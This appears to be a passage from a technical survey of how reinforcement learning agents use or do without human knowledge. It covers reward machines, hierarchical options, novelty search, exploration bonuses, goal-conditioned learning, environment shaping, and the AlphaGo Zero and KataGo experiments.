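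One of their algorithms learns an option for each move between stages. The option for getting coffee earns a bonus when the agent picks up the coffee, so the agent learns to go to the nearest coffee machine. In their example map, this leads to a worse route overall. Suppose, for example, that the nearest coffee machine is three moves away and nine moves from the office, while another is five moves away and four from the office. The option-based learner takes 12 moves, although a nine-move route is available.

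Their other algorithm, counterfactual experiences for reward machines, uses the same diagram but learns one policy for the whole task. The agent's state includes its position and the current stage. After every move, the algorithm works out what the reward and the next stage would have been in each of the other stages, and it learns from all these versions of the move. For example, if the agent walks into the office without coffee, it learns that this earns nothing, but also that the same step would have earned 1 with coffee. When it finds some coffee, it has already learned something about how to deliver it.

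This algorithm avoids the loss because the agent gets no bonus for the coffee itself. The value of reaching a coffee machine is the discounted reward for completing the delivery from there, so it accounts for the rest of the trip. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that the method converges to the best policy when the learner stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state.

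In their experiments, a simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points. By the end of training, it completed about nine laps per episode with the counterfactual method and about six with options. With options, it learned to run at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot before it could turn, while with the counterfactual method it learned to slow down first. An ordinary algorithm that made no use of the designer's description of the stages did no better than random movement after 30 million steps.

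Options did better in a second task, which Toro Icarte and colleagues designed to suit them. The robot had to run past a series of markers to a final point as quickly as possible, and reaching each marker quickly was nearly the best strategy overall. The robot arrived in fewer than 90 steps with options, while the counterfactual method was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. In the grid tasks, the option-based learner also improved faster at first, but it settled on worse policies.

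Neither algorithm can find a solution that the diagram doesn't reward. If a reward machine for the warehouse required the robot to pass the door before the exit counted, leaving through the hatch would earn no reward. Designers can reduce this risk by including only the stages that the task requires. In a set of tasks based on Minecraft, an earlier specification for building a bridge required the agent to get iron, then get wood, then use the factory. Toro Icarte and colleagues let the agent get the iron and wood in either order, so it could start with whichever was closer.

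### What decomposition saves

The taxi task shows why designers accept these losses. It has 500 states: 25 squares for the taxi, five possibilities for where the passenger is (at one of the four locations or in the taxi) and four destinations. But driving to a given location depends only on the taxi's square and that location, which makes 100 combinations. It doesn't matter whether the passenger is in the taxi or where they want to go. Leaving out such details is called state abstraction. The taxi can also learn just once how to drive to each location, then use the same skill for pick-ups and deliveries.

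Dietterich found that MAXQ with state abstraction learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for every action in every state. Without state abstraction, MAXQ performed about as well as the learning algorithm for abstract machines, or worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from letting the agent ignore parts of the state within each sub-task.

The agent can ignore these details because it learns each sub-task without considering what comes next. If the best way to drive to the pick-up point depended on the passenger's destination, the taxi would need a separate policy for each destination. The repaired maze has this drawback because its exit values of −2 and −6 are right for only one position of the goal. A designer who moves the goal may have to work out new ones. Without those values, the robot can reuse its policy for leaving the room wherever the goal is, although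 it will sometimes use the wrong exit.

In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) measured how much re-using learned skills can help an agent find its first successes. They let reward machines call one another, so that a machine for making a book could use existing machines for making paper and leather. The agents learned simple tasks first, then explored harder ones by running the skills they already had.

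In a grid of four rooms with lava in each, agents that explored with single moves needed 128 times as many episodes as agents that explored with skills to collect enough successful examples of one harder task. In a small open grid with lava, they needed 53 times as many. Skills made less difference in the open grid without lava, where episodes were long and random movement reached the important squares easily. The resulting policies were recursively optimal at best, so they could contain the same kind of mistake as the maze policy.

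Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider it impractical to write these hierarchies by hand, and their agents learn them from successful and failed attempts. Other agents also discover their own sub-goals, which removes some of the designer's assumptions but raises the problem of choosing useful ones.

### How much of the benefit is exploration

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the reasons for these gains. They pointed out that when an agent can observe the full state, a policy that chooses a new action at every step can be optimal. A hierarchy can't improve on that policy, so any advantage must come from making a good policy easier to find.

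In four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks. In the main hierarchical method, a higher-level policy chose a target position every 10 steps, and a lower-level policy earned reward for moving the robot towards it. Hierarchical agents learned to do the tasks well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

There were two main explanations to test. The hierarchy might make it easier to learn from experience, since choosing a position is simpler than choosing the force on each joint. Or it might help the robot explore, since heading for one position for several steps takes it further than random twitching.

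To test whether the hierarchy mainly made learning easier, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow" agent that had no hierarchy and controlled the joints directly. In each batch of its training data, 30% came from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. If the hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the shadow agent should have struggled even with this data, but it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth. It needed to learn from the total reward over several steps at a time, but an agent can do this without a hierarchy. Ordinary agents that learned this way without the hierarchical agent's experience still failed.

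Nachum and colleagues then tried to get the same exploration without a hierarchy. One method trained two policies, one to do the task and the other to reach random positions, and switched between them every few steps. Another trained five policies on the task's own reward and regularly switched to one of them at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks.

This is good evidence for part of the critics' position. In these tasks, the agent could get most of the benefit of sub-tasks during training and still end up with a policy that chose its own joint movements at every step. The method with five policies didn't need a designer to choose a type of sub-goal, though the other method needed someone to decide that positions were useful things to aim for.

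However, Nachum and colleagues studied only four related tasks and a few hierarchical designs. They didn't test whether skills transfer to new tasks, the benefit that both Dietterich and Furelos-Blanco's team emphasise.

### Keeping single actions available

The designer can also make sub-tasks optional. If the agent can choose single actions as well as options, the options rule out no policies, and Sutton and colleagues proved that their method then converges to the best policy overall. Dietterich adds that it is hard to prove anything about how much the options speed up learning in this case, and that they may even slow it down.

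The warehouse shows both effects. Suppose the robot has its usual four moves, plus an option at the loading bay that takes it straight to the door. The hatch route still has the highest return, and a robot that keeps exploring will eventually find it. But the robot now has five choices at the loading bay instead of four, so if it chooses at random, it leaves through the hatch once in 1,280 episodes instead of once in 1,024. It leaves through the door about as often, because the option replaces four moves it would otherwise have to get right by chance.

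The simple learner, which repeats whatever first earned it a reward, therefore settles on the hatch in about half of its runs, compared with 64 in 65 runs without the option. In return, it gets out after about 635 episodes on average instead of about 1,000. If the hatch were blocked, the option would cut the average from 65,536 episodes to about 1,260.

In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) studied this trade-off in tasks where each action has a predictable result and the only reward is at the goal. They measured the difficulty of learning from experience as the number of available actions multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution. If an agent has four actions and the average shortest solution takes 12, the difficulty is 48. Adding four skills doubles the number of actions, so the skills make learning easier only if they cut that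 average to fewer than six actions, counting each skill as one.

Whether they can do this depends on how much the solutions have in common. Li and colleagues defined a measure of incompressibility, I, which is near 0 when solutions share many patterns and near 1 when they share almost none. They then considered macroactions, which are skills that always perform the same sequence of moves. In tasks where no sequence of moves solves more than one starting state, they proved that

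new difficulty / old difficulty ≥ I × (n₁ log n₀) / (n₀ log n₁)

where n₀ is the number of actions before the macroactions are available and n₁ the number afterwards. Going from four actions to eight gives a ratio of at least 1.33 × I. If I is above 0.75, any four macroactions make learning from experience harder, however carefully the designer chooses them.

Li and colleagues measured the difficulty of exploration separately, as the chance that random choices reach the goal. Their bound for exploration has no penalty for adding actions. They proved that in some tasks a set of skills can make exploration easier while making learning from experience harder, which fits with Nachum and colleagues' experimental results. But in other tasks, every possible set of macroactions makes exploration harder.

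They tested the measure on four tasks, using options that an existing algorithm had discovered. The last column shows the steps the agent needed with these options as a percentage of the steps it needed without them.

| Task | Incompressibility | Steps needed with options |
|---|---|---|
| Walking along a cliff edge in a grid | 0.00 | 0.0007% |
| A grid with objects (CompILE2) | 0.15 | 0.02% |
| Sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles | 0.52 | 64% |
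| 2×2×2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 73% |

The pattern is clear, but it comes from only four tasks, and the figures for the two puzzles varied a lot between runs. The table also can't show harm, because Li and colleagues recorded 100% for any run in which the options didn't help. Li again concludes in a later thesis, *The Limits of Temporal Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2025), that macroactions make performance worse when successful solutions have very little in common.

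Li and colleagues also observe that researchers didn't use skills in most of reinforcement learning's major successes, including superhuman scores on all the standard Atari games and the discovery of faster sorting algorithms. They suggest that designers avoid skills partly because it is hard to tell in advance whether they will help.

### Tight and loose sub-tasks in table tennis

Most of these experiments measured speed and return. Mahjourian, Miikkulainen and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Learning of Robot Table Tennis Through Self-Play*, also looked at whether looser sub-tasks led to new strategies. They trained two simulated robot arms to keep a rally going, using a hierarchy with a strategy policy at the top. Once per exchange, this policy set a target for a striking skill, and a hand-written controller moved the arm.

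In the most constrained version, the strategy policy chose only where the ball should land and how fast. Models trained on human strokes then determined how the paddle moved. This version could combine human strokes in new ways but couldn't produce a completely different kind of stroke.

A looser version let the strategy policy choose the paddle's angle and speed, but the designers still supplied a model that predicted the ball's path so the paddle would be in the right place. Two further versions gave less help, with the policy having to work out where and when to meet the ball in one, and control the speed of every joint throughout the rally in the other.

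| What the policy chose | Help that remained | Training | Average rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ball lands | Human strokes, ball prediction, paddle controller | About 84,000 exchanges | 17.4 exchanges |
| How to swing the paddle | Ball prediction, paddle controller | About 560,000 exchanges | 111.9 exchanges |
| How, where and when to swing | Paddle controller | About 1.7 million exchanges | About 40, still improving |
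| Speed of every joint | None of these | About 2 million episodes | About 1 exchange |

With human strokes, the robots averaged four exchanges per rally before any practice and about eight after 24,000 exchanges of practice. The researchers stopped these rallies at 10 exchanges. With free strokes, the robots averaged one exchange at first and needed roughly 180,000 exchanges of practice to reach four, but they eventually played far longer rallies. They had learned to hit the ball slowly and high, so that it cleared the net easily and came down within comfortable reach of the other robot. When the researchers rewarded them for winning instead, they learned to bounce the ball over their opponent's reach.

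Mahjourian and colleagues describe these as new strokes that the human players hadn't demonstrated. They therefore meet the definition of a novel strategy, and the robots found them only after the designers removed a restriction. But the human strokes may not explain the whole gap in performance. The models behind the tightest version didn't include the net's position, and many of that version's failed returns in earlier tests had gone into the net.

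The two versions with the least help did worse than the one with free strokes, despite more training. The comparison with joint control isn't exact, because the researchers used a different learning algorithm and trained on shorter rallies. But the new strokes came from robots that still had a ball predictor and a paddle controller. Without that help, the robots spent much of their training just learning to hit the ball.

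## Exploration bonuses and sub-goals that the agent finds itself

The designers of the table tennis robots had to decide which help to keep and which to remove. Researchers have tried to avoid such decisions by letting the agent generate its own intermediate targets. It can look for situations it hasn't seen before, or return to promising places and explore from there. These targets don't specify a strategy, but the designer still has to make some choices in every method.

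### Rewarding new behaviour instead of progress

Rewarding progress towards a goal can lead a search into a dead end. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call an objective deceptive when this happens. One of their examples is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls their fingers apart. To get free, the wearer first has to push them together, which looks like a step backwards.

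Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already produced. They used it to train a population of neural networks, each controlling a simulated robot:

1. Run each network and describe its behaviour in numbers, such as the robot's final position.
2. Score the behaviour by its average distance from the k most similar ones, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
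3. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score is high enough.
4. Make new networks by recombining and randomly changing the ones with the highest scores, and repeat.

The score is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

where μ₁ to μₖ are the most similar behaviours. If k is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3. If many networks have already done almost the same thing, it is close to 0.

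Lehman and Stanley tested this on robots that had to reach a goal in a maze. The ordinary method scored each network by how close its robot was to the goal when time ran out, while novelty search compared the robots' final positions with one another. A third method gave the networks random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
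|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many trials as the ordinary method. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot in one of them had to move much further away before it could get closer. The ordinary score still ranked a robot at the goal above all others, so the best policy under that score was the right one, but the score made it very hard to find.

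Removing the outer walls let robots leave the maze. Novelty search then rewarded them for reaching new places outside, which taught them nothing about getting through the maze.

### The measure of novelty is also a design choice

Someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of these differences "must be fitted to the domain", and *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that they embrace this subjectivity.

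Their experiments show how much the choice can matter. When they described behaviour only by the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. This measure treats two robots on opposite sides of the maze as identical if they are equally far from the goal. But novelty search worked about as well when they recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, and it still solved the maze consistently when they recorded only which quarter of the maze the robot finished in.

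That tolerance may not extend to other tasks. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can do badly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes differences unrelated to the task, and combines novelty search with an ordinary objective to reduce the problem. In *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen look for ways to learn the measure of behaviour, because hand-designed measures are limited by their human designers.

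Still, choosing this measure takes less knowledge than writing a good progress reward. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) explain in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* that the designer must know which features of behaviour affect success, but not how they affect it. In the warehouse, a designer who knew no route to the exit could still record the last square the robot reached. The first square towards the hatch would be as novel as the first towards the door. This is a counterexample to the critics' premise that intermediate targets encode only strategies the designers know. But if the designer recorded only progress along the door route, every square on the way to the hatch would look the same, and the robot would have little reason to explore them.

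### Bonuses for surprising states

Novelty search scores a whole run, but an agent can also receive a bonus at each step for reaching an unfamiliar state. Researchers call this bonus an intrinsic reward because it comes from the agent's own experience rather than from the task. The simplest version counts visits to each state and gives a smaller bonus for each repeat visit. Counting works poorly when the agent sees camera images or game screens, since it may never see exactly the same one twice.

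In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replaced the count with a prediction error. They used a neural network with fixed random weights to turn each screen into a list of numbers, then trained a second network to predict those numbers. The agent's bonus is the size of the second network's error, which becomes small for the kinds of screen that network has seen often but is large for unfamiliar ones.

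*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* tested its exploration bonus on several Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent moving at random almost never scores. On that game, the agent did better than the average human player and occasionally finished the first level. As far as its authors knew, no earlier method had beaten the human average on that game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

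The designer still has to choose how much the bonus counts relative to the game's own score. The bonus isn't generally potential-based, so it can change which policy scores best, although it shrinks as the agent gets used to its surroundings. However, it doesn't shrink when observations stay unpredictable. In what is known as the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for failing to predict what it will see next may stay in front of a television showing random noise.

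Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, address this by rewarding actions whose later consequences are hard to predict. In the ideal case, the expected reward for taking action a in state s is

H(future state | s, a) + E[log p(future state)]

The first term is high when the action could lead to many different states. The second is high when the agent has often reached those states before, which keeps it from simply seeking the strangest ones. Fresh random noise at every step doesn't help predict where the agent will go, so the learned representation leaves it out. Adding the noise didn't affect performance in the noisy-TV test. The agents also explored simulated mazes and a Minecraft-like game widely without any task reward, but visiting more states doesn't necessarily mean finding a better way to do a task.

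### Returning to a promising place before exploring

An agent can find a promising area and then fail to return to it. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) identify two causes. The agent may forget how to get back, or its random exploratory moves may knock it off course on the way.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of states and the ways to reach them. It picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring, and then explores from there. It adds any interestingly different states it finds to the archive. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, compares this to lighting a house one room at a time, with each new room next to one that is already lit.

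Suppose the hatch in the warehouse is bricked up, and the robot keeps a list of squares it has reached. In each episode it picks a square at random from the list, repeats the moves that led there, then tries one random move. Adding a second square takes 4 episodes on average, a third takes 8, and so on. The robot gets out after 4 + 8 + … + 32 = 144 episodes on average, compared with 65,536 for random movement and about 510 with the designer's bonus for the door. With the hatch open, the robot would eventually find both routes, since it keeps returning to squares on each.

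Ecoffet and colleagues reported that Go-Explore solved every Atari game on which earlier algorithms had failed to outperform people. The method needs a rule to decide when two states are different enough to store separately, because an archive of every slightly different screen would be useless. It also needs a reliable way to return to a stored state, which is easy in the warehouse because the same moves always lead to the same square. For less predictable settings, the first version added a second phase that made the solutions more robust.

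### Options learned from experience

An agent can also turn its discoveries into options. In 2001, Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed finding states that are common in successful episodes but rare in failed ones, such as a doorway between two rooms. The agent makes each of these states a sub-goal and learns an option for reaching it.

Letting the agent find its own sub-goals removes the need for a hand-made one, but the agent has to succeed a few times first. Its sub-goals also reflect how it has succeeded so far. A warehouse robot that has only left by the door would pick the door as its sub-goal, just as the designer did.

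Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues avoided the need for early successes in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018). Their agent receives a random skill number at the start of each episode and earns reward when a second network can predict the number from the states the agent visits. The agent therefore learns skills that lead to clearly different states. The designer still has to choose the number of skills, and the reward doesn't favour useful differences over useless ones.

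### Learning from one distant goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave an agent even less guidance. They showed it one example of the final state, such as a block in the correct bin, and let it practise. It received no demonstrations, sub-goals or rewards, not even a reward for success.

The agent learns by contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Here, a matching pair consists of a state and action together with a state that the agent reached later in the same episode. For a mismatched pair, the later state comes from elsewhere in the agent's experience. After training, the score of an action a in state s for a goal g is approximately

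φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

where φ and ψ are lists of numbers that the network learns, and p is the probability of reaching g, with later arrivals counting for less. If an action makes a state ten times as likely as usual, its score is log 10, or about 2.3. Every episode provides training data, because the agent always ends up somewhere. When Liu and colleagues collected new data, they always told the agent to aim for the one difficult goal.

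The experiments used three tasks with a simulated robot arm and one with a spiral maze. An agent acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze.

| Task | Average episodes before the first success |
|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Navigating a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Inserting a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

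Before succeeding at the arm tasks, the agents learned to move the hand, then push the object, then pick it up. They also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Their final success rates were considerably higher than those of agents that practised on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people.

The single-goal agents also did much better than agents trained with SAC on a dense reward, which rarely reached the goal. But Liu and colleagues note that earlier methods had solved these tasks with dense rewards, so the comparison shows only that single-goal training can beat one standard algorithm with a dense reward.

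Training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced different strategies for moving the block. One agent pushed it against the wall of the bin and flicked it out, while another picked it up and dropped it in the other bin. A third chose between these methods depending on where the block started. The goal specified only where the block should end up, so these count as novel strategies under the definition used here. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been creative because they lacked human guidance. However, the paper describes this variety only in single-goal agents, so it isn't clear that agents with more help would have been less varied.

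### Why one goal can be enough

Liu and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the method explored so well. A follow-up paper, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025), showed that, under an assumption about how the network learns, the agent acts as if it received a reward of ψ(s) · ψ(g) in each state. This number measures how similar the network's representations of the state and the goal are. This dense reward comes from learning rather than from a designer.

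At first, almost every state looks like the goal. When the agent visits an area without finding the goal, training makes that area look less like the goal, so the agent moves on to places it hasn't ruled out. Once it reaches the goal, the states along the successful path look more like the goal, and the agent repeats that path.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by changing the representations directly. When they made a patch of a maze resemble the goal, the agent often detoured to it, even on trips where it reached the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room and found another way. They also reproduced the exploration in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a neural network, by storing a short list of numbers for each state. The agent needed about 100 times as much experience when they instead stored a separate similarity score for every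 pair of states.

The explanation covers only tasks with a goal state to reach, and it doesn't guarantee fast learning. In the worst case, the agent might have to search every state. Its tendency to repeat a successful path could also stop it from finding a better one. If the warehouse robot first got out by the door, the squares on that route would start to look more like the exit, and the robot would be less likely to try the hatch.

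In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) applied the method to small battles based on the video game *StarCraft II*. In four of the five main scenarios, it was the only one of the three methods tested that won any battles, and in the fifth it won about three times as often as the next best. The other two methods received a reward only for winning. The units learned to retreat while shooting and to concentrate their fire on one enemy, rediscovering tactics that experienced players already use.

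The researchers defined the goal as reducing the enemies' total health to zero. Total health also falls when the team is only partly successful, so this definition directs the learner to a useful measure of progress. Nimonkar and colleagues found that the method wasn't very sensitive to the definition of the goal, but acknowledge that the definition can change what the agents learn and that some tasks are hard to express as goals. Eysenbach worked on both follow-up studies, so neither is an independent test of the original result.

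More computation may extend what the method can do. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) used networks with up to 1,024 layers, compared with the usual two to five in reinforcement learning. The deeper networks performed 2 to 50 times better and learned qualitatively different behaviours. This fits Sutton's argument that methods that can use more computation eventually do better than methods that rely on built-in knowledge.

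### Generating the tasks as well

An agent can also learn difficult skills by practising on easier tasks first. Automatic curricula choose goals or starting positions for the agent and make them harder as it improves. Liu and colleagues say that these methods have done very well in some settings but are hard to extend beyond two-dimensional navigation.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) went further with *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, which also generates the environments. POET pairs each simulated two-legged walker with its own obstacle course. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes three steps that POET repeats: it creates new courses by randomly changing existing ones whose walkers have reached a minimum score, trains each walker on its own course, and moves walkers between courses when they do better elsewhere.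 Some walkers learned ways of walking on one course that helped them on another and that they would not otherwise have found.

The designers choose the walker's body, the kinds of obstacle that can appear and the minimum score, but they don't have to specify these ways of walking or the order of the courses. If the obstacles never include anything to climb, training on them will not produce a climbing strategy.

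Researchers call a system open-ended if it can keep producing new things. Edward Hughes and colleagues gave this a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They imagine an observer who watches the system's products, such as designs or policies, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

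- **Novelty:** for any fixed t, products further in the future eventually become harder to predict. For every T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the history makes any given product easier to predict, so ℓ(t, T) falls as t increases.

A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because watching it for longer doesn't make the next image easier to predict. But the definition doesn't require the products to be useful, so a system could be open-ended without ever finding a better way to do the designer's task.

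### The work that goes into an environment

Even when an agent sets its own goals, someone usually has to make its environment suitable for learning. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) call this work environment shaping in their position paper *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*. It includes choosing the agent's reward, what it observes, what its actions do, where it starts and when an episode ends. They argue that this manual work is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on a wide range of robot tasks.

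To measure the effect of the shaping, they took three simulated tasks from a popular benchmark and removed one part of the shaping at a time. The table shows the trained agents' scores in an environment without shaping. Higher scores are better, and scores for different robots aren't comparable.

| Change to the training environment | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
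| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Unprocessed motor commands | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Unprocessed observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early end to failed episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| One starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| One goal | 141,155 | Not reported | −2,516 |

For the humanoid, switching to a sparse reward lowered the score by about 30%, while using raw observations or motor commands reduced it to almost zero. An experiment that compares only dense and sparse rewards can therefore leave most of the designer's help in place. Some shaping lowered performance, though. The robot hand scored more than three times as high when it trained with one goal, probably because the test also used only one.

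Some of these choices also limit which policies are possible. The policies for the hand and the four-legged robot output target joint positions, which a hand-written controller turns into motor forces. The controller can produce only some of the possible forces, so it rules out some movements whatever the reward. However, both robots learned much less well without it.

Park and colleagues also tried to automate the work with Eureka, the system that uses a language model to write rewards. On the four-legged robot, the human design scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward, 0.967 when it designed only the observations and 0.982 when it designed only the actions. But its score fell to 0.536 when it designed the reward and actions together and to 0.196 when it designed the reward and observations, and it produced no working code when it designed all three. Eureka used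 GPT-4 in these tests, so a current model might do much better. Park and colleagues also ran a separate search over designs people had already made, changing one part of the environment at a time. This search could get stuck until two or more parts changed together.

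## Human knowledge in systems that play Go, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Minecraft

The best-known game-playing systems also depended on human knowledge, which their designers supplied through recorded games, extra rewards, scripts, training targets and the design of the game environment. For several of these systems, the researchers also trained a version without some of that knowledge. These comparisons show how much the knowledge mattered, at a much larger scale than most of the experiments so far.

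### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compare several versions of DeepMind's Go program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The original AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by reinforcement learning. A second network, trained on games the policy network played against itself, learned to predict the winner. During a match, both networks guided a search through possible moves and replies. In March 2016, one version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

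AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, starting from random play with only the stones on the board as input. Its designers still gave it the rules, a way to score finished games, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They let it play every legal move, including a kind of self-damaging move that all previous programs had ruled out.

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and a prediction v of who will win. Before each move in self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search produces new probabilities π(a), which usually favour much stronger moves than p(a) does. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

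(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost. (The full formula also includes a small penalty on large network weights.)

The second term is what a supervised learner would use to copy an expert, so AlphaGo Zero gets detailed guidance on every move. It resembles a student in on-policy distillation, except that its teacher is its own search, which gets stronger as the network improves. The critics' argument therefore has to be about where the feedback comes from and whether it can improve beyond what the designers know, rather than about how detailed it is.

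After three days of training on 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This is probably the most famous evidence for learning without human examples, but the two programs also differed substantially in their search and network design. Silver and colleagues compared the old and new network designs using the same set of self-play games. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Combining the separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions added about another 600.

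Two other comparisons are more informative. The first is between AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, and a network of the same design trained to predict moves in human games. The human-trained network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it within 24 hours. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves more often, 54.3% of the time compared with 49.0%, so AlphaGo Zero played better but less like a person. However, the human-trained network never went on to learn from its own games, so the comparison shows that self-play beats pure copying, but not that human examples are a bad place to start.

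The second comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It also kept some hand-made descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human play didn't limit it to human strength. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. Master's human examples may explain some of that gap, but so may its hand-made descriptions of the board or a difference in the amount of training.

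### Opening patterns that the program found and dropped

Go players study joseki, sequences of moves in the corners that experts consider good for both sides. Silver and colleagues tracked when these sequences appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games. AlphaGo Zero found five common human joseki during training and played each more often at some stages than at others. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also use. It later played a new variation more often.

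The program discovered joseki that Go players already knew, but it came to prefer variations that were new to them. A penalty for departing from human joseki could have done harm by discouraging the program from replacing them with something it found better.

AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. Ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but the program learned them only much later in its training. A designer might have sped this up by arranging the lessons in the usual human order, but the program reached superhuman strength without such help.

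*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to chess and shogi as well as Go.

### Go knowledge that doesn't recommend moves

David Wu's program KataGo also started from random play and used no outside games, but Wu added some knowledge of Go to its training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about one-fiftieth of the computation.

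One of his additions was to train the network to predict the final score and who would own each of the 361 points on the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership labels show that the mistake was there, whereas the network would need many games to learn this from wins and losses alone. The labels record only how the game ended, so they don't favor any particular move.

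Wu measured the value of each addition by removing it and retraining for about two days. The table shows how much more training KataGo needed to reach the same strength without each addition.

| What Wu removed | Specific to Go? | Training needed, compared with the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Special inputs and end-of-game shortcuts | Yes | 1.55 times |
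| Layers that combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Varying the amount of search between moves | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Forced trials of unusual moves | No | 1.25 times |

To discover new moves, AlphaZero occasionally makes its search try moves that the network doesn't recommend. Wu noticed that the search could drop a good move of this kind because it looked bad at first. KataGo therefore forces the search to give each of these moves a minimum number of trials. If a move still looks bad, the program leaves the extra trials out of the training target, so the network doesn't learn to play it just because the search had to try it.

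KataGo shows that designers can use what they know about a task without assuming how to do it well. But Wu measured playing strength and not new strategies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ownership targets made KataGo's play more or less varied.

An agent that learns by self-play, without human examples, can still miss winning strategies. By 2022, KataGo had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days and was the strongest publicly available Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that programs trained specifically to attack KataGo could beat it.

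### How AlphaStar used human games

StarCraft II is much harder to explore. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army in real time, while seeing only part of the map. At each step there are about 10²⁶ possible actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why self-play alone is likely to get stuck. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. To find out that aircraft can be better, it would need to get thousands of steps right, which is very unlikely by chance.

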